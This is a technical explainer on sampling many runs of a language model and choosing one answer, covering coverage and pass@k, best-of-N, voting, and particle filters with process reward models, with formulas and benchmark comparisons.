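# Resampling many runs of a language model: what it can and cannot guarantee about output quality

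## Many runs, one answer: the basic ideas

Population methods run a language model several times on one task and use the outputs to produce a single answer. Researchers usually discuss them as inference-time scaling or test-time compute, because they use extra computation while the model is answering and don't change its training. In the simplest version, a program asks the model the same question a few dozen times and returns the most common answer. Other versions score partial answers, delete the weak ones, copy the promising ones and have the model continue from the copies. A run is one sampled output, which can be a short answer, a chain of reasoning or an agent's whole session on a piece of software. The population is the N runs for one task, and the base model is the model before any selection is applied to its outputs.

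More runs make it more likely that at least one output is good. Whether the user receives that output depends on the rule for choosing among the runs, and usually on a scorer, which is anything that grades outputs. Reported gains often don't separate the effect of more runs from the effect of selection.

### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, a low one concentrates them on the most probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the single most probable one. Each chosen token becomes part of the text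 the model continues from, so two runs that differ at the tenth word can end in different answers. According to *M-GATE* (2026), repeated runs differ most in reasoning models, because an early difference can compound over a long chain of thought.

In practice, outputs can vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen. *GYROval* (2026) reports a test in which Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. After the company made the arithmetic independent of the server's load,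 all 1,000 completions were identical.

Outputs vary far more at ordinary temperatures than at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats of a prompt at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while at 0.7 almost every run gave a distinct output. Users cannot lower the temperature on some current models. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the temperature for that Anthropic model must be 1.0 or unset, and Anthropic instructs users of Fable 5.2 to omit the setting.

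### Five ways to return one answer

| Procedure | Rule | What it needs | Result if every run is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | Return any one run | Nothing | A wrong answer |
| Vote | Return the most frequent answer | Answers that a program can compare | The most common wrong answer |
| Retrying | Draw fresh runs until one passes a check | A verifier, which accepts or rejects | No answer, or a wrong one that the check let through |
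| Best-of-N | Return the run with the highest score | A scorer that ranks | The wrong answer with the highest score |
| Particle filter | Copy and drop partial runs during the writing, then return one of the finished runs | A scorer for unfinished text | A wrong answer |

The random pick is the baseline. It is right exactly as often as a single run, however large N is, so any improvement has to come from the rule. Retrying is the only one of the five that can return no answer, which is an advantage when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

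### Coverage

Coverage is the chance that at least one of N runs is correct. Suppose that each run on a task is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. One run fails with probability $1-p$, all N fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and therefore

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 50$, the chance that every run fails is $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08, so coverage is 92%. Ninety runs raise it to 99%. With $p = 0.001$, fifty runs give only 5%, and with $p = 0$ no number of runs helps. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a case where $p$ was at or near zero. In *Large Language Monkeys*, they drew 10,000 runs per problem from Pythia models on a set of competitive programming tasks, and no run solved any of them. They suspected that Pythia's training had included too little code.

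The formula assumes that runs are independent, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) treats that assumption as sound for separate completions of the same prompt. A misconception that the model carries into every run lowers $p$ but leaves the runs independent. Copies in a particle filter are not independent, because they share their opening text.

A more common mistake is to use a benchmark's average success rate as $p$. If one of ten tasks has $p = 0.5$ and the other nine have $p = 0$, the average is 5%, as in the example above, but fifty runs per task solve only 10% of the tasks, not the 92% that the formula gives. Real benchmarks are less extreme but have the same problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and attempts to jailbreak frontier models with 159 harmful prompts. On each problem,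 the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of runs, as the formula predicts. The average over problems improved far more slowly, roughly as a power of $N$. They attribute the difference to problems with a tiny $p$, which remain unsolved long after the others are solved and so account for most of the remaining failures. For instance, if the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $N$ runs is $1/(N+1)$, so halving it takes about twice as many runs.

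Published work usually reports coverage as pass@k, with k for the number of runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, warn against estimating $p$ from a sample and putting the estimate into the formula, because the result is biased. They draw $n \geq k$ runs, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

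which is the share of all k-sized subsets of the n runs that contain a correct one. With one correct run in twenty and $k = 10$ this gives 50%, where the plug-in estimate gives 40%. Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature rises with k. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for a single run and 0.8 for a hundred, since coverage rewards variety and a single run does not.

### Picking a good run, and having grounds to trust it

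High coverage means only that the population probably contains a good output. The procedure still has to pick it, and the user needs some reason to believe the returned output is good. The coverage formula accounts for neither. In the example with $p = 0.05$, the fifty runs contain 2.5 correct ones on average, and a run picked at random from the fifty is still correct only 5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of run matters on 164 Python problems. A fine-tuned Codex model solved 37.7% of them with one run. With 100 runs per problem, at least one run passed the unit tests on 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the run with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, without using the tests, solved 44.5%. That is a gain of about 7 points over a single run, compared with the 40 points that a perfect choice among the same runs would have gained. The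 gap can also widen with more runs. Brown and colleagues increased the number of runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 on mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, and the share of problems with at least one correct run rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, majority voting and reward models, which choose without the answer key, improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

If a program retries until its code passes a suite of unit tests, the code may well be correct, but the user knows only that it passed. How strongly this suggests that the code is correct depends on how often wrong code also passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a larger compute budget does not help to tell a false positive (a wrong output that the verifier accepts) from a true positive. Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because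 they often use the same tests to select an answer and to grade it. Stroebl and colleagues selected answers with the original tests of two coding benchmarks, and the wrong answers among them showed up only when graded with much larger test suites.

A correct final answer can be weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, note that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. This doesn't matter to a user who wants only the number, but it does to one who plans to reuse the argument.

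### Kinds of scorer

Scorers differ in what they return and in how they can be wrong. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so a proof that passes does establish the formal statement, though someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the question. Stroebl and colleagues class such tools as oracle verifiers. Unit tests run a program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They take little compute and are objective, but they cover only the cases that someone wrote down. The Codex benchmark averaged 7.7 tests per problem.

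A judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. It works on almost any task, including those without a test suite, such as writing essays or plans. A reward model is a model that developers have trained to score an output's quality as a number. Cobbe and colleagues use the word "verifier" for what this report calls a reward model. Their model estimates the probability that each solution is correct, and the program returns the top-ranked one. A true verifier can reject every output because it checks each one against a criterion, whereas a ranking always puts some output first, even if all of them are wrong.

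Methods that intervene while the model is writing need a process reward model, which scores unfinished outputs. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal score for a partial output $x$ as the average final reward if the base model continued from $x$ many times. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that average is the chance that the run will end in a correct answer. Existing process reward models only approximate this ideal, and practitioners without a process reward model sometimes use a judge or the model's own log-probabilities instead.

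None of these scorers measures true quality, meaning how well the output does what the user wants. They come closest when the task has a formal specification.

### Weights and target distributions

One idea covers several of the procedures. The base model defines a distribution over outputs: each output $y$ has some probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ of appearing in a run. Give every output a non-negative weight $w(y)$ that depends on its score. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total gives a new distribution,

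$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y')\,w(y')}.$$

Golowich and colleagues call this the tilted distribution. If correct outputs have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, it contains only the correct outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the base model.

The denominator is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute, so a program uses a population of runs to approximate the target. It draws N runs from the base model, computes their weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$, and returns run $i$ with probability $w_i/(w_1+\dots+w_N)$. With a single run, the output has the same distribution as the base model's. As N grows, the distribution of the returned output approaches the target.

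If the base model is right 5% of the time, and the scorer gives right outputs a weight of 10 and wrong ones a weight of 1, the target is right with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.95)$, about 34%. If another 5% of runs contain a plausible error that the scorer also weights at 10, the probability drops to $0.5/(0.5+0.5+0.9)$, about 26%. Using a thousand runs instead of fifty brings the procedure closer to 26% but doesn't change that figure. Changing it requires different weights, a scorer that catches the plausible error, or a base model that is right more often. No weight can help with an output that the base model never produces, because its probability of zero stays zero after the multiplication.

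Unlike taking the top score, a weighted draw can return a lower-scoring run. A run with twice the weight of another is returned twice as often. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, give this as their main reason for sampling instead of searching for the maximum. They expect errors in the reward model to do less damage if the top-scoring run is not chosen every time.

### Two meanings of "resampling"

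Researchers use the word "resampling" for two operations. Stroebl and colleagues use it to mean drawing fresh outputs until one passes a verifier. In statistics, and in the work of Puri and colleagues, it means replacing a population with copies of its members, chosen at random in proportion to their weights. For example, four partial runs A, B, C and D with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 might become A, A, B and C.

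Drawing fresh runs and copying existing ones have nearly opposite effects. Fresh runs add new outputs and so raise coverage. Copying itself adds nothing new and usually removes some variety (D is gone for good); new text appears only when the model continues from the copies and the two As diverge. From here on, "resampling" is used only in the statistical sense, and "retrying" means drawing fresh runs until one passes a check. The limits in the title of Stroebl and colleagues' paper are therefore limits of retrying, and they do not apply to particle filters without a further argument.

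### Origins

Particle filters are much older than language models. Puri and colleagues trace them to papers from 1986 and 1997, and Golowich and colleagues mention robot localisation among the early uses, where each particle is a guess at the robot's position and sensor readings determine the weights. Work on language models began with complete outputs. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to score solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, generated 100 solutions per problem and returned the top one, which helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Beyond 400 solutions, the results got worse. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google used no trained scorer in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They sampled 40 chains of reasoning and took a majority vote over the final answers, which raised PaLM-540B's score from 56.5%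 to 74.4% on the same kind of problem. *TinyGSM* (2023) again used a trained scorer, this time to get small models past 80%. Brown and colleagues then increased the number of runs into the thousands and showed how much more coverage improves than selection does. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, 250 runs of an open model raised the share with at least one passing fix from 15.9% to 56%. Newer models have long since surpassed all these results. In 2025, Puri and colleagues combined particle filters with language models by having the language model propose each next step of a solution and a process reward model supply the weights.

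## Running a particle filter over partial outputs

Best-of-N scores a run only after the model has finished it, so a run that goes wrong in its first line uses as much computation as a good one. A particle filter scores, drops and copies runs while the model is still writing them. Each partial run is a particle. The method is often called sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC.

### The algorithm

Golowich and colleagues analyse the following version:

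1. Start N empty particles from the prompt. They all have the same starting score, which is the scorer's estimate for the prompt alone.
2. Let the model extend each particle by one step, for example one line of a solution. The model samples the N extensions independently.
3. Score each extended particle.
4. Set each particle's weight to its new score divided by its parent's score, meaning the score of the same text before the extension.
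5. Resample: draw N particles from the population, with replacement, each with a probability proportional to its weight.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every particle is complete. In the last round, draw a single particle by weight and return it.

The division in step 4 prevents double counting. A parent with a high score has probably received several copies already, and a second reward for the same score would favour its descendants twice. Write $V(x_h)$ for the score of a particle after $h$ steps. Over a whole run of $H$ steps, the weights multiply to

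$$\frac{V(x_1)}{V(x_0)}\cdot\frac{V(x_2)}{V(x_1)}\cdots\frac{V(x_H)}{V(x_{H-1})}=\frac{V(x_H)}{V(x_0)}.$$

All the intermediate scores cancel, and $V(x_0)$ is the same for every particle. The target is therefore the distribution of finished runs weighted by their final scores. The intermediate scores affect only how well a limited number of particles approximates it. Without the division, each run would be weighted by the product of all the scores it received along the way, which gives a different target. Other rules for turning scores into weights give other targets.

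Particles rarely finish at the same time. Under this rule, a finished particle has a weight of 1 in every later round because its score no longer changes. It can still gain copies or disappear, depending on how the scores of the unfinished particles change.

### One round with four particles

Suppose four particles share a parent with a score of 0.4, meaning the scorer gives the parent a 40% chance of ending in a correct answer. The model extends each particle by one step, and the scorer scores them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

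| Particle | New score | Weight | Share of the total | Average number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 44% | 1.78 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 22% | 0.89 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 22% | 0.89 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11% | 0.44 |

The simplest way to resample is to make four independent draws. D then disappears with probability $(8/9)^4$, about 62%, but even A disappears with probability $(5/9)^4$, about 10%. Systematic resampling, which Golowich and colleagues use, removes most of this randomness. It places the four shares end to end on a line of length 1, so that A covers 0 to 0.444, B continues to 0.667, C to 0.889 and D to 1. It then draws one random number between 0 and 0.25, and takes the particles at that point and at the points 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 further along. If the number is 0.10, the four points are 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, and the new population is A, A, B and C. A always receives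 one or two copies, because its part of the line is longer than one gap between points but shorter than two.

In the next round, the parents' scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. If the new scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 1, 0.75, 1.5 and 1. The continuation of B gets the largest weight because its score rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The particle with a score of 0.8 gets a smaller weight because resampling already gave its line a second copy in the previous round for that high score.

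The effective sample size (ESS) describes how evenly the weights are spread:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the first round it is $4.5^2/(4+1+1+0.25)=3.24$, so the four particles are worth about as much as 3.24 equally weighted ones. In the second round it is 3.75. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, divide the ESS by N to compare populations of different sizes. For the first round this gives 0.81.

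### Beam search and best-of-N

Beam search also scores partial outputs, but at each step it deterministically keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and discards the rest. This is risky if early scores are wrong. Xu's *Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning* shows a mathematics problem on which a process reward model gave 0.9453 to the first step of a wrong solution and 0.5156 to the first step of a correct one. Suppose a population of four contains two copies of each first step. A beam search that keeps the best two permanently loses the correct step. In a particle filter, the wrong step has 65% of the weight, so four independent draws lose the correct one with probability $0.65^4$, about 18%.

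Xu compares the method to a filter that locates a ship from noisy GPS readings. In his simulation, a filter with 500 particles had an average error of 0.46, against 0.76 for the raw readings. He argues that a particle filter can likewise find correct solutions more reliably than the reward model it depends on. The comparison holds only in part, because random errors in successive GPS readings tend to cancel, while a reward model that scores a wrong approach too highly may keep doing so at every later step. In that case, each round of resampling makes the mistake more common. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their own improved filter can mitigate overconfident scores but not a consistently inaccurate scorer.

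Best-of-N keeps all the variety of the base model and needs only one score per run. A particle filter reduces to best-of-N if a single step covers the whole output and the program returns the top-scoring particle.

A particle filter and best-of-N use similar amounts of compute to generate text, but the filter uses much more to score it. Puri and colleagues put the runtime of a particle filter close to that of N complete runs if the software stores and reuses its computations for shared opening text (prefix caching). But a filter also has to score every particle in every round. On the MATH500 benchmark, Golowich and colleagues used 32 particles of up to 2,048 tokens in blocks of 64, which requires about 1,000 scores per problem, compared with 32 for best-of-N. Their scorer was a 7-billion-parameter model, several times larger than the model that wrote the solutions, and they identify calls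 to it as the main bottleneck. Comparisons at an equal number of generations don't count this extra compute.

### Step length, schedule, temperature and final pick

Short steps catch errors early, but they need more scoring and give the population more chances to lose variety. They can also end at points where the scorer works badly. Golowich and colleagues used blocks of 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. They found that the reward model's scores were often unreliable when text broke off mid-sentence or mid-formula, so they cut each block back to the last full stop, line break or similar mark. Puri and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the model to write numbered steps. Giannone and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per step and up to 300 steps.

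A common rule in statistics is to resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold such as N/2. Until then, the program keeps every particle and multiplies its weight by the new ratio in each round. In the four-particle example, the ESS of 3.24 is above the threshold of 2, so the program would keep all four particles and carry the weights 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 forward. The rule matters most with independent draws, which lose particles even when the scores contain no information. If 32 particles have equal weights, one round of independent draws removes each with probability $(31/32)^{32}$, or about 36% of them on average, while systematic resampling keeps all 32.

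The temperature must be above zero, because copies of a particle differ only once the model samples different continuations. Within the usual range, the exact value seems to matter little. On 100 mathematics problems, Puri and colleagues saw only small differences between temperatures of 0.4 and 1.0. They settled on 0.8, which Golowich and colleagues also used.

The choice of final answer has a larger effect. A weighted draw returns a sample from the approximated target distribution, but most users want one correct answer, not a representative sample. Puri, Golowich, Giannone and their colleagues all return the finished particle with the highest score. Puri and colleagues call this standard practice and adopt it for a fair comparison with earlier work, though they think a weighted vote would better reflect the whole population of particles. Taking the top score turns the last stage into best-of-N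 among the surviving particles, so it can also select a wrong answer that the scorer overrates.

### Collapse onto one ancestor

Resampling removes lines of descent, and no later step restores them. After enough rounds, all N particles descend from a single early one and share its opening text, including any error in it. This happens by chance even when the particles have equal weights. If the program also draws independently, it takes about $2(N-1)$ rounds on average for all the particles to share one ancestor, which is 62 rounds for 32 particles and 14 for eight. Unequal weights shorten the time. Tasks with more steps are therefore at greater risk, and according to Giannone and colleagues, solutions to AIME problems tend to have about ten times as many steps as those to easier benchmarks.

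The ESS falls during a collapse, but it can be high again afterward. Four copies of particle A that all receive the same score in the next round have an ESS of 4, the highest possible value, even though they share every word except those of the last step. It helps to record which original particle each survivor descends from, and to count the distinct ancestors along with computing the ESS.

Giannone and colleagues attribute early collapse to overconfident scores. They took 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems, estimated each one's real chance of success by having the model complete it many times, and compared these estimates with the reward model's scores. The scores were consistently too high. The damage comes from differences between scores that the early text does not justify, since inflation by the same factor everywhere cancels when each score is divided by its parent's.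 The first lines of a solution contain little information about whether it will succeed, so a good scorer would give most openings similar scores.

They also report that success on AIME 2025 correlated strongly with the ESS. The correlation fits their explanation, but it may partly reflect problem difficulty. On an easy problem, most partial solutions are good and receive similar scores, so the ESS and the success rate would both be high even if neither affected the other.

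Dividing the particles among several separate filters is a simple precaution, since particles in different filters cannot share an ancestor. On 100 MATH500 problems with Llama-3.2-1B, Puri and colleagues found that several filters of 16 particles each did better overall than one large filter with the same total budget. Running one filter repeatedly and carrying a particle from each pass into the next brought no marked benefit.

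### Entropic particle filtering

Giannone and colleagues developed entropic particle filtering to keep the population varied during the early steps. Their filter uses exponentials of the scores as weights, and it flattens these weights when too few particles hold most of the total. At step $t$ of $T$ it calculates a resampling temperature

$$\tau_t=\frac{N}{\text{ESS}_t}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

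and replaces each weight $w$ by $w^{1/\tau_t}$. This temperature affects only the resampling and has nothing to do with the temperature at which the model writes. For example, four particles with weights of 20, 1, 1 and 1 have an ESS of 1.31, and the first has 87% of the total weight. One tenth of the way through the solution, $\tau_t$ is 2.74. The first weight drops from 20 to about 3, and its share to 50%. Halfway through, the same weights would leave it with 70%, because the filter trusts later scores more.

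The correction applies only during the first half of the steps, and only when the ESS is at most half of N. Under these conditions $\tau_t$ is never below 1, so the correction can only flatten the weights. Any reimplementation needs scores on a wider scale than probabilities, such as log-odds. If the scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, their exponentials differ by a factor of at most 2.72, so the ESS cannot fall below 79% of N and the correction never applies.

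An optional addition, look-ahead modulation, has the model write one trial step for each particle before resampling. The program multiplies each particle's weight by the score of its trial step, resamples, and throws the trial text away. This adds an extra round of writing and scoring each time the program uses it, which is on 10–12% of steps according to the slides for the ICML 2026 version, by Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2026). On AIME 2024, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the entropic filter did about as well using 8 particles with look-ahead as it did using 32 without. With a model of 7 billion parameters, it needed 16 particles with look-ahead.

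The following table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over five runs and over populations of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off.

| Model and year of AIME | Best-of-N | Plain particle filter | Entropic filter | Entropic filter with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
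| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

The entropic filter scores higher than the plain one in six of the eight rows, but the difference is clear in only some of those. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points in a single run. The plain filter's lead over best-of-N also varies, from 0.2 points in the last row to 6.2 for Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024.

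When Giannone and colleagues weight their averages towards small populations, the plain filter is ahead of their method for three of the four models on AIME 2024 and one of the four on AIME 2025, although they describe their method's advantage as largest at those sizes. Their headline gain of up to 50% is a relative increase in what they call task reward, for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, and the smallest gain at any population size there is 8%.

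### Earlier filters for language models

The first particle filters for language models were mostly meant to control what a model writes. Lew and colleagues (2023) let a user describe the desired text as a short probabilistic program, and the filter steers the model towards text that satisfies it. Loula and colleagues (2025) used the approach for syntactic and semantic constraints, such as code that must be valid and behave correctly. These filters work at the level of tokens, and a rule or program can often be used to detect early that a partial text cannot satisfy the constraint.

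Mathematics problems offer no such rule, because a wrong first step can look well formed. The filter therefore needs an estimate of how a partial solution will turn out. Zhao and colleagues (2024) train "twist functions" to make these estimates, in a method called twisted sequential Monte Carlo. A twist function plays the same role as a process reward model. Feng and colleagues (2024) applied the method to mathematics, and according to Puri and colleagues it requires a ground-truth verifier and joint training of the generator with the value function.

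Puri and colleagues used neither, relying on existing models with no further training. With DeepSeekMath-7B, the same generator Feng and colleagues had used, they solved 75.4% of MATH500 with 128 particles. That is 14.6 points more than Feng and colleagues had reported, with fewer than half as many samples. Puri and colleagues compared their result with published figures because the earlier method's code was not available, and the two teams used different scorers.

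### Benchmark results

Puri and colleagues presented their filter at NeurIPS 2025. In the main experiment, every population method had 32 generations per problem, and those that needed a scorer used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table shows the percentage of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 that each method solved, then the number it solved of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. "Single run" is one output at temperature 0. DVTS is a variant of beam search that explores several separate branches in parallel.

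| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 54.4 / 1 | 70.0 / 3 | 79.6 / 5 |
| Vote | 61.0 / 2 | 79.6 / 6 | 84.0 / 4 |
| Best-of-N | 67.8 / 1 | 81.8 / 4 | 82.6 / 5 |
| Beam search | 76.2 / 5 | 83.0 / 4 | 86.9 / 7 |
| DVTS | 76.6 / 4 | 82.8 / 5 | 84.6 / 6 |
| Particle filter | 79.3 / 6 | 84.6 / 7 | 87.7 / 10 |

The particle filter comes first in every column. On MATH500 it leads best-of-N by 11.5, 2.8 and 5.1 points, but beam search by only 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8. With 500 problems, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, although comparing methods on the same problems is somewhat more precise. On AIME, the lead over beam search is one to three problems. The results are good evidence that scoring outputs as they are written helps, but much weaker evidence that resampling at random is better than keeping the top scores, as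 beam search does.

With 64 particles, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 49.9% to 74.4% on MATH500, and from two to five of the 30 AIME problems. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, rose from 26.8% to 59.6%. Stronger models gained less, partly because they had less room to improve. Microsoft's phi-4 went from 79.8% to 83.6%.

Puri and colleagues stress that their filter lets small models match much larger ones. With four particles, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B passed GPT-4o's 76.2% on MATH500. But the same model also passed GPT-4o with a simple vote over 32 generations, which needs no scorer. With the filter, Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly exceeded the 87.0% scored on MATH500 by o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but it solved 10 AIME problems to o1-preview's 12. The claim that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times faster refers to the number of generations. To match a filter with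 eight particles, DVTS needed 32 generations on Llama-3.2-1B and 128 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The plain particle filter did less well in later tests by Giannone and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the first study. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same reward model on 128 MATH500 problems. The filter solved 60.2%, beam search 62.5% and best-of-N 57.8%, so the filter solved three fewer problems than beam search. On OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, the filter solved 8.6% with this model and best-of-N 10.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter was ahead of beam search on MATH500, 70.3% to 66.4%, and slightly behind it on OmniMath.

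The two studies also report different absolute figures for the same model with the same kind of filter and the same reward model, 79.3% in one and 60.2% in the other. Giannone and colleagues tested only a subset of the problems and checked answers with a deliberately strict program, which probably explains part of the difference. A percentage from one study is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will do elsewhere, even on the same benchmark.

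### Gains and losses on single problems

A filter that collapses early leaves fewer different answers to choose from than best-of-N does, so it may do worse on some problems, which an average can hide. Golowich and colleagues therefore compared the two methods problem by problem. They ran each method 100 times on every MATH500 problem with a small Qwen2.5 model, using 32 particles for the filter and 32 runs for best-of-N, and returned the top-scoring output in both cases.

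On the vast majority of problems, the particle filter was at least as accurate as best-of-N. The same comparison on AIME 2024 and 2025 gave similar results, though there were exceptions on both benchmarks. With 100 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so some of the apparent losses and small gains are noise. At least for this model and scorer, the average improvement doesn't come from a few large gains that outweigh widespread losses.

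Golowich and colleagues then varied how sharply the reward model separated good partial solutions from bad ones, on ten of the MATH500 problems. Sharper scores often gave higher accuracy, even where they moved the population further from the ideal target distribution. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some kinds of correct solution, which is acceptable for someone who needs only one correct solution.

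This seems to conflict with entropic filtering, which improves results by making the weights flatter. The two results may be compatible, because entropic filtering flattens the weights only in the first half of a solution, and its largest gains came on AIME, where solutions are long and an early selection mistake can affect more of the later steps. Ten problems are too few to settle how sharp the weights should be. The best setting probably depends on the length of the task and on how early the scorer becomes informative.

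### Other subjects and reasoning models

Puri and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks outside pure mathematics. On 325 chemistry questions from NumGLUE, which mostly require numerical reasoning, a filter with 32 particles answered 84.2% correctly, compared with 80.9% for best-of-N and 71.7% for a single run. On the 150 questions of FinanceBench, which are about real financial documents, a filter with eight particles reached 70.3%, compared with 68.7% for a vote and 68.0% for best-of-N. The filter's lead over the vote is only two or three questions, and the vote doesn't need a scorer.

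Both tests used the reward model trained on mathematics. Puri and colleagues were surprised at how well it worked and suggest that such models learn to evaluate reasoning in general. But chemistry calculations and financial figures are close to mathematics, so the results don't show that the model would be useful for scoring an essay or a legal argument. A filter for those would first need a scoring method whose scores for unfinished texts help predict the quality of the finished ones.

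Reasoning models have learned to explore and correct themselves within one long run. Giannone and colleagues compared small models of this kind with search on AIME 2025. With thinking mode off and up to 12,000 tokens per response, Qwen3-1.7B solved 16.6% of the problems in a single run, 26.6% with a plain particle filter, 28.8% with best-of-N and 38.9% with the entropic filter. With thinking mode on and up to 32,000 tokens, it solved 35.5% in a single run.

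The entropic filter scored slightly higher than the model's own reasoning, though three particles of 12,000 tokens can use more tokens than the single long run. Best-of-N on top of thinking mode scored higher than both, at 41.1%. The comparison did not include a particle filter on top of thinking mode, the combination that a user of a current reasoning model would want to know about.

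## Turning a judge's or reward model's score into a weight

A particle filter gives a particle with twice the weight twice as many copies on average, so scores can be used directly as weights only if their ratios are meaningful, and most scores' ratios aren't. If a judge gives one essay 8 out of 10 and another 4, the first isn't necessarily twice as likely to be good. If the judge gives nearly everything a 9, a 9 provides almost no information about quality.

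For tasks with right and wrong answers, probability theory says what the weight should be. Suppose the aim is to sample from the correct outputs of the base model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a partial text $x$ among the runs that end correctly is

$$P(x\mid\text{correct})=\frac{P(x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid x)}{P(\text{correct})}.$$

Sampling the particles from the base model already accounts for $P(x)$, and the denominator is the same for every particle. The weight should therefore be proportional to $P(\text{correct}\mid x)$, the score that an ideal process reward model would return. Statisticians call this factor a likelihood, and only its ratios between particles matter. The same reasoning applies to an essay, which has no correct answer, once the user chooses a yes-or-no condition, such as whether an expert editor would accept it.

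### Three rules for the same four scores

The four particles in the earlier example shared a parent and scored 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Three common rules turn these scores into quite different shares of the total weight.

| Particle | Score | Proportional to the score | Softmax of the score | Softmax of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 44% | 35% | 72% |
| B | 0.4 | 22% | 23% | 12% |
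| C | 0.4 | 22% | 23% | 12% |
| D | 0.2 | 11% | 19% | 4% |

A softmax raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. The log-odds of a score $s$ are $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and exponentiating them gives the odds, so the weights in the last column are proportional to 4, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.25.

If the scores really are chances of success, the proportional rule is the right one. The softmax of the raw scores is too flat, because it gives a run that is certain to fail more than a third of the weight of one that is certain to succeed. The log-odds rule is too steep, especially near the top of the scale. A run with a 99% chance of success is only 1.1 times as likely to succeed as one with a 90% chance, but its odds are 11 times as high.

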